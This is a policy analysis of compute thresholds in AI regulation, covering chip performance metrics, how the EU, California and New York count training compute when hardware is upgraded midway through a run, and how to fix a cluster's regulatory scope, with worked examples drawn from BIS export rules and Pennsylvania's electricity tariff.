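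A chip's memory capacity determines how large a model fits on a given number of chips. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, determines how long the processor waits for data. Erben and colleagues name this waiting as one reason training runs usually achieve only 20 to 60 percent of peak speed. Bandwidth often matters even more when a finished model is generating text than during training.

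*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a BIS rule on exports to China and Macau, sets limits on both processing speed and memory bandwidth. Officials review an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets other conditions. Otherwise, they presume the application should be denied. The H200 is below both limits. A chip with the same TPP but a bandwidth of 7,000 gigabytes per second would not qualify for case-by-case review.

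The bandwidth definition includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package. It excludes remote memory that the chip reaches over a network connection only if the exporter counts that connection in a separate figure for interconnect bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't keep bandwidth out of the application by moving the memory.

The draft treaty's memory limit applies to capacity instead, though Scher and colleagues still consider speed more important. For a cluster threshold as high as 10^20 FLOP/s, a memory limit would probably add little, since an operator with enough memory for a cluster that size almost always has enough processors too. A memory limit is more useful for small clusters and for rules that also cover running finished models.

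### Power and achieved performance

Power draw is attractive to a regulator because an inspector can read it from a meter. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. But newer chips do more work per watt. Suppose the chip worth 2.28 H100s draws 1.4 times as much power as an H100. A building with no spare electricity could hold fewer of the new chips, but replacing every H100 would still raise its computing capacity by about 60 percent. Its power draw would stay the same, so a power limit would not detect the upgrade. BIS seems to treat power as supporting information, since its 2026 rule requires exporters to report a chip's peak power consumption but sets no maximum.

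Another option is to measure the performance that the hardware achieves in use. Qualcomm argues that benchmarks and real uses ultimately determine what a processor can do. Peak figures can mislead. If an operator gets 45 percent utilisation from its H100s but only 35 percent from the newer chips, perhaps because the software isn't ready, each new chip is worth about 1.8 H100s, not the 2.28 that peak figures suggest.

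Achieved performance is the right basis for a run threshold because the law counts operations that chips have carried out. It is a poor basis for a cluster threshold because better software could suddenly push a cluster over the limit, and an operator could stay below the limit by running an inefficient test. Peak speed suits a cluster threshold better because it changes only when the hardware or its official rating does.

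An inspector can still check the rating. Under the 2026 export rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the total processing performance (TPP) and memory figures. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. Regulators could use the same method for a domestic threshold when an operator installs a chip with no public data sheet.

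### Updating the number

A fixed cluster threshold covers clusters with fewer chips as chips improve. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes 101,000 H100s but only 44,400 of the newer chips, and after another improvement of the same size, 19,500 would be enough. A run threshold has a similar problem because the computing used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

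Regulators also have a reason to lower the compute threshold, because better algorithms make a model trained just below a fixed limit more capable every year. The right direction depends on whether the regulator wants to examine only the few most advanced models or every model with a certain level of ability.

An indexed threshold changes automatically, without an amendment. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and if the largest run grew four-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. But developers can't plan around a number that depends on their competitors, and a company could move it by choosing when to disclose a large run. The formula also doesn't account for better algorithms. Drafters can also create an index by accident. A limit of "100,000 leading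 chips" more than doubles when a chip worth 2.28 H100s comes out. Stating the limit as 100,000 H100-equivalents keeps it fixed.

A timetable of future limits is more predictable. In its January 2025 rule for chip factories, BIS used the number of transistors to help identify chips that needed no licence. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to be 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule left a gap by giving no figure for 2028. A timetable also doesn't bind the agency that wrote it. The National Law Review reports that BIS tightened its controls on chip factories in November 2026, before the first of these steps was due.

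Under scheduled review, officials look at the evidence on fixed dates. In 2023, BIS promised to review its chip controls regularly. At the time, an older limit on whole computers was about to rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, another measure of speed. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year. At recent growth rates, training compute would double between reviews, so the threshold needs to be somewhat above the compute used for current models. They also suggest publishing likely ranges for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which limit will apply when it ends.

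A review achieves little if only the legislature can change the threshold. Delegated amendment lets an agency or expert body change it. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology develops. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change training limits and cluster sizes immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. Most large training runs last longer than thirty days, so a run could start under one limit, continue under an emergency limit and finish after the original limit had returned.

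Delegation works best with a review date, since an agency that can act at any time may also delay. The same review should cover the counting rules, because changing them can change a run's total even if the threshold stays the same. The Commission can revise its guidelines whenever it considers this necessary, and switching to 16-bit equivalents would lower the example run's total from 6 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25.

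## Counting a training run whose hardware changes midway

A run threshold applies to a single compute total, even if the developer trained the model on several sets of chips. The European Commission gives a method for calculating that total in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

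### The Commission's formula

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they are in use in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) applies the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and adds up the results. If the chips differ in type, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

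Providers may use another method if they believe its result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The margin allows for imprecise measurement but doesn't change the EU threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still be within the margin. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 must notify the Commission, even though its true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24.

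The other method in the annex starts from the model's design. For some large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

In the formula, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Hardware doesn't appear in the formula, so an upgrade can't change the result unless the developer also changes the model or the amount of data. The approximation works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their providers can instead multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

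The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is probably the original with the wrong year. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but none of the changes Mayer Brown describes affects the compute threshold.

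The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher limit, and the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

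### A 120-day run on three sets of chips

Suppose a developer trains a model for 120 days under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the level that Executive Order 14110 used and California's law on advanced AI models uses now. The developer starts with 20,000 H100s and adds 10,000 more after day 60. After day 90, it moves the run to 20,000 newer chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each.

| Days | Chips | Utilisation | Operations in the period | Total so far |
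|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 20,000 H100s | 40% | 4.10 × 10^25 | 4.10 × 10^25 |
| 61–90 | 30,000 H100s | 40% | 3.08 × 10^25 | 7.18 × 10^25 |
| 91–120 | 20,000 newer chips | 35% | 4.08 × 10^25 | 1.13 × 10^26 |

The first row is 20,000 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 utilisation. The last period has a third fewer chips and lower utilisation than the second, but it adds a third more operations. The total passes 10^26 on day 111.

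A forecast based only on the opening hardware would be 8.2 × 10^25, which is below the limit. The actual total is 37 percent higher than that, outside the Commission's 30 percent margin. Even if the developer had kept the 30,000 H100s until day 120 and never bought the newer chips, the first expansion would have brought the total to 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the limit.

This assumes that the developer uses the extra capacity to perform more training operations than it first planned. If it had kept to the original model and data, the 30,000 H100s would have finished training on day 100, with a total of 8.2 × 10^25 operations. A forecast based on hardware therefore needs checking against the training plan. For a dense model, 6 · P · D provides that check. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the final total of 1.13 × 10^26 after about 18.8 trillion tokens.

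If each hardware configuration counted as a new run, no part of this training would reach half the limit. The same approach would undermine the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In one week, 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform 4.8 × 10^24 operations, so a developer who replaced a few of them every week could train for years without any single run reaching the threshold.

The Commission's instruction to start a new period when the number of chips changes does not cover upgrades that leave the number the same. Suppose a developer replaces all 20,000 H100s with 20,000 newer chips after day 50 of a 60-day run, with utilisation at 40 percent throughout. Because the number of chips is constant, a provider could treat the run as one period and use the average of the two peak speeds. This gives 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while the correct total is 5.0 × 10^25. If the replacement comes after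 day 10 instead, the average gives the same result, but the correct total is 8.5 × 10^25. A safer rule is to start a new period whenever the number, type or utilisation of the chips changes.

An operator who replaces chips every week could have dozens of periods to count. Using chip-hours is easier because the formula multiplies the number of chips by time, so a provider can add up the hours for all chips of one type, however often their number changed. The Commission does this in one example, starting from 200,000 hours on A100s. In the 120-day run, the H100s ran for 50.4 million chip-hours and the newer chips for 14.4 million. Multiplying each figure by 3,600 seconds and by that type's peak speed and utilisation, then adding the results, gives the same total as the table. If a type's utilisation varied, the provider needs an average weighted by chip-hours.

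### When old and new chips differ in utilisation

The weighted average can also be inaccurate when two types of chip work side by side. The Commission weights peak speed by the number of chips but doesn't specify how to average utilisation. The natural choice is to weight every chip equally. If 20,000 H100s and 10,000 of the newer chips train one model together, the H100s' utilisation then gets two-thirds of the weight.

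| H100 utilisation | Newer chips' utilisation | Speed from the two averages (FLOP/s) | Speed from each type separately (FLOP/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.69 × 10^19 | 1.69 × 10^19 | None |
| 45% | 35% | 1.76 × 10^19 | 1.68 × 10^19 | 5% too high |
| 45% | 20% | 1.55 × 10^19 | 1.34 × 10^19 | 16% too high |
| 35% | 45% | 1.62 × 10^19 | 1.70 × 10^19 | 5% too low |

The newer chips are a third of the total but provide more than half of the peak capacity, so their utilisation should carry more than half of the weight. Equal weights give the older chips too much influence, which makes the result too high if the newer chips are less busy than the older ones and too low if they are busier.

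In a mixed cluster, the faster chips often wait for the slower ones, so the estimate will usually be too high. An overestimate is less worrying for a regulator than an underestimate, but it could lead a provider near the threshold to take on duties that don't apply to it. Calculating N · L · H · U for each chip type and adding the results avoids the problem. All the errors in the table are within the 30 percent margin, so they would probably be acceptable under the guidelines. The drafter of a new rule still has no reason to repeat them, since a provider that knows each chip type's utilisation already has the figures for the exact sum.

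### What joins the phases into one run

The three phases of the 120-day training period count as one run, even though no machine is used in all three, because each phase after the first starts from the weights (the model's parameters) that the previous one produced. On day 91, the newer chips load a checkpoint from the H100s and continue updating those weights.

The European Commission reaches this result in two ways. First, it counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a broad collection of data. Any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. Second, if a developer declares a new model but starts it from existing weights, the computation that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. Renaming the model on day 91 would therefore leave the earlier 7.18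 × 10^25 FLOP in the count.

The same applies to the operator from the opening example, who replaces 1,200 chips a week for fifty weeks. If it trains one model on that cluster all year, that is one run, and the operations done by both retired and new chips count toward its total. If it discards the weights and starts again from random ones, it begins a new run with a total of zero, even on the same machines.

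A developer can also split a run between copies of the model. For example, after day 90 it could keep training one copy on the 30,000 H100s while the newer chips train another, then average the two sets of weights on day 120. The Commission counts the training of all weights that a provider combines, so the total is 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the last thirty days of training for both copies.

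According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that takes over another's weights and modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a second company ran the last phase of the example on its own behalf, it would use 4.08 × 10^25 FLOP, or 57 percent of the original 7.18 × 10^25, and become a provider. A contractor doing the same work for the original developer would not become one, because work on the provider's behalf remains part of the original model's development.

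Checking for inherited weights is a good test, but it misses distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Distillation can transfer much of the teacher's ability without copying any weights, and an upgrade is a convenient time to do it. The developer in the example could stop on day 90 and use the newer chips to train a new student from the model it had so far. Because the Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher, the student's total would be about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the student were nearly as capable as a model that had continued from the old weights.

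Casper and colleagues would count the training of teacher models, which would put the total at 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP. This closes a loophole, but a developer may use one large teacher for many small students. A student trained with 10^23 FLOP would then count as a model above 10^26, though it may be far less capable than its teacher. For a rule meant to pick out the most capable models, a reasonable compromise is to count the teacher only when the student comes close to it in size or measured ability.

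### Pauses, restarts and repeated work

Pausing a training run, whether for a week to install new chips or for a year, adds nothing to the total. The count resumes where it left off once training continues from the saved weights. The provider only has to use the same period for training time and utilisation in the formula. Suppose a run takes 65 calendar days, including five days without any training, and utilisation was 40 percent while the chips were working. The provider can use 60 days at 40 percent or 65 days at 36.9 percent. If it combines 65 days with 40 percent, the estimate is 8 percent too high.

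Restarts are harder to count because the chips redo whatever they had done since the latest checkpoint. Meta recorded more than eight interruptions a day during its Llama 3 run. If eight interruptions a day each erase ten minutes of finished work, the chips spend about 5.6 percent of the day on operations that contribute nothing to the final model. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a run that totals 1.03 × 10^26 would exceed the limit if the lost work counts, but would fall below it, at 9.7 × 10^25, if it doesn't.

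The Commission's guidelines don't mention training steps lost in a crash. They generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updated its parameters. The lost steps did update parameters, but the developer then replaced those parameters with older ones. Since nothing from the lost steps survives in the finished model, it is probably better to read the guidelines as excluding them.

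Similarly, Erben and colleagues would by default include all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates "in deployed models", and allow specific exclusions under clear criteria. By contrast, the broad count that Casper and colleagues propose seems to include failed work. Counting failed work makes it harder for a developer to exclude parts of a run by labelling them failures.

The main argument against counting lost work is that the total would depend on how reliable the machines were. Two developers could train identical models on the same data, and the one whose chips failed more often would have the higher count. A newly installed cluster may well fail more often in its first weeks, so an upgrade could raise the total without making the model more capable. A workable rule would count all operations at first and let the provider subtract lost work that it can document.

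The two estimation methods also treat lost work differently. A hardware-based estimate includes it because the chips were running, unless the provider measures utilisation from useful progress alone. The formula 6 · P · D leaves it out if D counts each token only as often as it contributed to the surviving weights. A provider near the threshold could therefore choose the method that gives the result it prefers. A drafter can prevent this by stating whether lost work counts under either method.

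Work that a developer discards on purpose needs separate treatment. Suppose a developer starts two copies from the day-60 checkpoint with different settings, trains both for five days on 15,000 H100s each, and keeps the better one. The rejected copy took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission excludes computation that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research, and the rejected copy could fit that description. But the Commission's rule for synthetic data (training data generated by an AI model) suggests the opposite. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. The same reasoning would include the rejected copy, and Casper and colleagues' broader principle would include it more directly.

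Some of the other exclusions are easier to apply. Providers can leave out the computation used to test the finished model, train separate models that score its answers, and generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. They have to include the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public.

The Commission also excludes recomputation of activations, the intermediate results of a training step. A developer short of memory can delete these results and calculate them again later. Full recomputation raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, so the chips in a run counted at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would actually perform 1.2 × 10^26. If the developer moved to chips with more memory halfway through, it could stop recomputing, and the chips would do less work for the same progress. Because recomputation is excluded, that upgrade would not change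 the total, provided that the utilisation figure also leaves out recomputation.

### When a provider must notify after an upgrade

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider therefore has to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission expects the provider to keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life.

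The 120-day run would exceed the EU threshold on day 15, and its provider would know this before starting. In a run one-tenth the size, the forecast might pass the threshold only after training has begun. This smaller run starts with 2,000 H100s and a forecast of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider doesn't notify the Commission. On day 40, the provider decides to use 3,000 H100s from day 61 and 2,000 newer chips from day 91, and to continue training until day 120. The new forecast is 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

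| Event that starts the two weeks | Day of the event | Last day to notify |
|---|---|---|
| The company commits the new chips to the run | 40 | 54 |
| The extra H100s are installed | 60 | 74 |
| The total passes 10^25 FLOP | 111 | 125 |

Under the third reading, the provider could notify five days after training ended. The Act rules this out because the deadline runs from the day the provider knows that the model will meet the threshold, which here is day 40, when the company changes its plan. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. For this upgrade, that would also be day 40.

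Real plans are often less definite. The company might order chips on day 40 without deciding whether to use them for this model, or the supplier might deliver late. The Commission expects notification before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. It doesn't define that phrase as a probability, and Erben and colleagues call for more clarity about how certain a provider has to be. An order alone probably isn't enough to require notification if the company could use the chips for several projects. The case is clearer by day 60, when the run has used 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP and another sixty days on 3,000 H100s would bring it to 1.03 × 10^25, even without the newer chips.

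A compliance officer can repeat this calculation whenever the plan changes by adding the operations already performed to those still planned. The person who approves new hardware for a run should therefore tell whoever is responsible for the forecast before the chips arrive. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

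The other duties apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition, even if the provider notifies late. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to notify. A provider can argue in its notification that its model isn't among the most advanced despite the compute used. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A large amount of further training on upgraded hardware could be such a change.

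The system depends on providers reporting their own forecasts honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which several organisations and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute claims. An outside check of a changed forecast would need dated planning records as well as logs from the chips, since the deadline depends on when the provider knew.

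### What California and New York count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. All three phases of the 120-day run therefore count, and so would further training after release. Because integer operations count too, a developer can't lower the total by switching to chips that do part of the work in whole numbers.

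SB 53 also counts planned computation. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more computation than the limit. In the full-size example, that would happen when the company adopts the larger training plan, well before day 111. Unlike the EU, California doesn't set a two-week deadline for reporting the new forecast. Its definition also doesn't specify how to treat lost work, synthetic data or the training of a teacher model, so a developer has to decide these points without guidance like the Commission's annex.

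New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training. Using prices from a fixed date makes them predictable, but it works badly for a run whose hardware is upgraded midway. If the newer chips in the example weren't yet for rent on day 1, they had no starting price, and the developer would have had to estimate one for 14.4 million chip-hours.

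That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million. The student in the distillation example would probably have met the cost test, but the clause wouldn't have applied because its teacher had used only 7.18 × 10^25 operations by day 90, too few to count as a frontier model. Casper and colleagues' method would have covered the combination, because it adds the teacher's computation to the student's.

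New York later amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the changes included a revenue test of $500 million a year for the developers with the main duties. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a training run starts in 2026 and continues past that date, the operations performed in 2026 should still count, because a threshold on the computation used to train a model covers all of its training.

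## Fixing the scope at installation

A run threshold requires a running total, because every operation counts toward it. For a cluster threshold, the drafter can use a simpler rule that classifies the cluster once and keeps that classification when the hardware changes. The regulator chooses a counting date, records the operator's existing or planned hardware as of that date, compares its capacity with the threshold, and states how long the classification lasts.

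### The fixing date

Suppose an operator plans a cluster of 120,000 H100s where the limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. It orders all the chips in January and obtains a site licence for them in February. The first 40,000 arrive in May and start running in June. In September, with 90,000 chips installed, the operator begins its first training run. The rest arrive by November.

| Fixing date | Evidence | H100s counted | Capacity (FLOP/s) | Result |
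|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, January | Purchase contract | 120,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 | Above the limit |
| Licence, February | Licence application | 120,000 | 1.19 × 10^20 | Above the limit |
| First delivery, May | Shipping papers | 40,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Below |
| First power-up, June | Test reports, electricity meter | 40,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Below |
| Start of first run, September | Training logs | 90,000 | 8.9 × 10^19 | Below |

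The finished cluster is the same in every row, but three of the five dates leave it outside the rule for good.

Fixing the scope when the chips are ordered lets the company know whether it is covered while it can still change its plans. But some orders are never completed, and a buyer can divide one purchase among several suppliers. Three contracts for 40,000 chips each would all be below the limit, so the rule has to add up every order for the same site. Licensing avoids this problem because the regulator decides what the application must include. But licensing works only where operators need permission to build, and most compute thresholds only require them to report.

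Delivery is documented in shipping papers that the operator didn't write. But a large order arrives in many loads, so the rule has to specify whether the first load counts, the last, or the one that crosses the limit. Power-up is the closest of these dates to when the cluster becomes useful, but it could mean the day the first rack is turned on or the day the whole cluster passes its tests. That ambiguity may explain the conflicting dates for the doubling of Colossus 1.

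The start of a run is the natural date for a run threshold, but a compute forecast based on the initial hardware can be far too low if the developer adds chips later, as in the 120-day example.

### The baseline and the classification

The record made on the fixing date is the baseline. It should give the number and exact version of the chips, their total TPP, the network's speed and layout, and the names of the owner and the operator. It should also list spare servers and empty racks, since they show how much room the operator has to expand.

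A cluster of 60,000 H100s has 949 million TPP, which is below the limit of 1.6 billion (10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic), so the regulator records it as outside the rule. The written decision should state the result, the aggregation rule and the conversion rate. Otherwise an official who repeats the calculation three years later and gets a different answer won't know whether the hardware changed or only the method.

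A classification can last for a set number of years, until a named event, or for the life of the cluster. The last option is vague when an operator gradually replaces every part, so the drafter has to decide what the classification applies to. Grandfathering, which exempts whatever existed when a rule took effect, raises the same question.

The operator that replaces 1,200 of its 60,000 H100s each week with chips twice as fast will have a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s when the last original chip has gone. If its exemption belongs to the site, the operator still keeps it at that point. If the exemption belongs to the chips, it shrinks with each H100 the operator retires, and the new chips count toward the threshold from the day they arrive. The new chips reach 10^20 FLOP/s on their own in week 43, eight weeks after the cluster as a whole does. If the exemption belongs to the company, it ends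 when the company sells the site, but the company might try to carry it to a new building.

### Installed, planned and maximum capacity

A regulator can base the scope on the chips already installed, the chips the operator plans to install, or the maximum number that a permit or the building allows. For a site built in stages, this choice often matters more than the date on which the scope is fixed.

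With its first 100,000 H100s, Colossus 1 was just below 10^20 FLOP/s. A classification based on installed capacity would have put it outside the rule and kept it there as it grew to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Musk had already announced plans to double the site's size, so a classification based on planned capacity would have counted 200,000 H100s, or 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and put it inside the rule from the start.

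If plans change and the operator in the table stops at 90,000 chips, a classification based on its order keeps it under the rule even though it never reached the limit. An operator that wants to avoid the rule can also describe only its first stage as the plan and present the next as a new decision. It helps to define the plan as everything the company expects to install within a stated period, such as a year. Meta's Prometheus site grew about eightfold in eight months, and a company is unlikely to plan an expansion of that size in less time than it takes to build.

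Maximum capacity doesn't depend on the operator's intentions. But a building's physical maximum is set by its power and cooling, so it rises as newer chips do more work per watt. A building that can power 90,000 H100s has a maximum of 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, below the limit. With the newer chips from the earlier power example, its maximum would be 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A permit that states the maximum in TPP avoids this, because the figure stays the same whichever chips the operator buys.

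### Pennsylvania's tariff for large electricity users

Electricity regulators have a similar problem with data centres that ask for a large connection but take several years to use its full capacity. In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission issued a model tariff, a set of standard terms for supplying large users. It is guidance for the utilities' own tariffs, according to the commission's *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026).

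Pennsylvania's model tariff applies at 50 megawatts (MW) for a single customer, or 100 MW combined for several customers located close together. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026) explains that these thresholds refer to maximum contract capacity, the most that a customer has contracted to draw. A data centre's own generators don't reduce the figure. A customer has three to five years to build up its load before a contract term of at least five years begins.

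For example, a data centre that contracts for 120 MW but draws 30 MW in its first year is subject to the tariff from the start, although its use is below the 50 MW threshold. After the build-up, it pays for at least 80 percent of its contract capacity, or 96 MW, even in a month when it uses 60 MW. After the initial term, it can give up as much as 20 percent of the capacity without a fee if it has given 48 months' notice. That would leave it with 96 MW, still well above the threshold. It must pay an exit fee for a larger cut.

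The minimum charge makes planned capacity a more reliable basis, because a customer that exaggerates its plans pays for power it doesn't need. A compute threshold carries no such charge, and operators gain by understating their plans, so a drafter who bases a threshold on planned capacity also needs to set a binding maximum.

Under the model tariff, existing large customers keep their old terms, though they can ask to switch to the new ones. Any load they add falls under the new terms. If a customer with 200 MW adds 60 MW, the utility can apply the old terms to the 200 MW and the new terms to the 60 MW. This prevents the customer from expanding indefinitely under its exemption without changing the terms for its original investment.

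A compute rule could copy this split, but it would have to specify how to measure the addition. Suppose an exempt cluster of 120,000 H100s gains 30,000 more. The new chips alone have 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below a limit of 10^20. If only additions count, the operator can install about 71,000 more H100s after these before the rule applies. If the old chips count too, the rule applies from the first new chip, because the original 120,000 already exceed the limit.

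Splitting the duties is harder still. A utility can divide a bill between old and new load, but a developer can't test only the part of a model it trained on new chips. The Pennsylvania approach therefore suits fees and hardware reports better than duties that concern the model.

K&L Gates notes that the commission also left the exact criteria for grouping neighbours under the 100 MW test to later proceedings on each utility's tariff. If a third customer with 20 MW joins two customers with 45 MW each, the group reaches 110 MW. Under a fixed scope, the newcomer shouldn't change the other two's status under the test. A compute rule that groups nearby clusters would need to rule this out explicitly, or one company's purchase could bring its neighbours under the rule.

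### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most detailed attempt to fix computing limits in advance. It exempted most sales to companies from the United States and eighteen partner destinations, and kept existing restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries. For everyone else, it counted chips in three ways.

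Each country had a total allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would count chips towards the allowance when it licensed them, so an order could use up part of it before the chips left the factory. To exclude speculative plans, BIS required applicants to submit a purchase order or an equally firm contract, and licences would generally expire after one year. A country that gave the US government security assurances could have its allowance doubled.

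Chips exported before 2025 didn't count toward a country's allowance, but this exemption didn't carry over to their replacements. Suppose a country had 40,000 H100s from 2024. It could add another 50,000 and have 90,000, while a country that started with none could have only 50,000. If the first country instead wanted to replace its old chips with a type rated at 36,000 TPP each, its allowance would cover only about 21,900 of them. Retiring the H100s wouldn't free any of the allowance, because they had never counted toward it.

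Small buyers had a separate yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s, for which the exporter needed no licence. It applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries couldn't each claim one. Because it followed the calendar year, a buyer could take 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. Replacement chips also counted against the allowance.

Companies that passed a security review could become approved data-centre operators with much higher limits. In each country where such a company had approval, its limit rose every quarter of 2025 and 2026, from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. These limits applied to the chips a company had installed. Chips that broke, or that the company lost, resold or moved elsewhere, no longer counted, so it could replace a broken chip with an identical one without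 using more of its limit.

BIS had fixed the timetable of limits in advance, but it counted the hardware a company had at the time. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 would have been at its limit of 1.58 billion TPP. Replacing them one for one with the 36,000-TPP chip would have raised its total to 3.6 billion, which a count of chips would not have shown. The limit didn't reach that level until the last quarter of 2026, so the company would have had to spread the upgrade over most of the year.

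The largest operators from partner countries instead had limits on shares of their computing power. An American company in this group, for example, could place no more than half of its AI computing power abroad. The foreign share can rise without any exports if a company retires hardware at home. A company with 48,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents abroad that retires 8,000 at home goes from 48 to 52 percent. The rule barred companies from "transferring or installing" too much abroad, so it is unclear whether retiring hardware at home would have broken it.

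Under the transitional terms, shipments already in transit on 15 May 2025, when companies had to start complying, could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. But exports would count towards the allowances from 13 January, when the new rule took effect. Buyers who rushed orders through in the four months before compliance began would therefore have used up part of their country's allowance, which removed much of the reason to hurry.

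The November 2026 replacement states that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the small-buyer allowance and the approved-data-centre scheme among the parts removed. A few provisions survived, including an exception for companies that make or store chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

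### The case for fixing the scope

Investors in a data centre want to know which rules will apply before they pay for it. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 60,000 chips cost nearly $1.9 billion. If the classification is fixed, the company can work out its regulatory costs before it borrows the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited predictability as its reason for publishing three years of limits for approved data centres.

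That certainty lasts only while the rule stays in force. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes how the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The formal rescission came eighteen months later, and Morrison Foerster point out that in the meantime it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. The replacement gives data centres that already serve restricted customers ninety days to obtain a licence, with no exemption for existing arrangements.

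A scope fixed at installation is easy to administer. If an operator replaces 1,200 chips a week and receives fifty deliveries in a year, the regulator needs to inspect only the first configuration, and the operator doesn't have to report each repair. Faulty GPUs alone interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run nearly three times a day, and few regulators would want a notice about each interruption.

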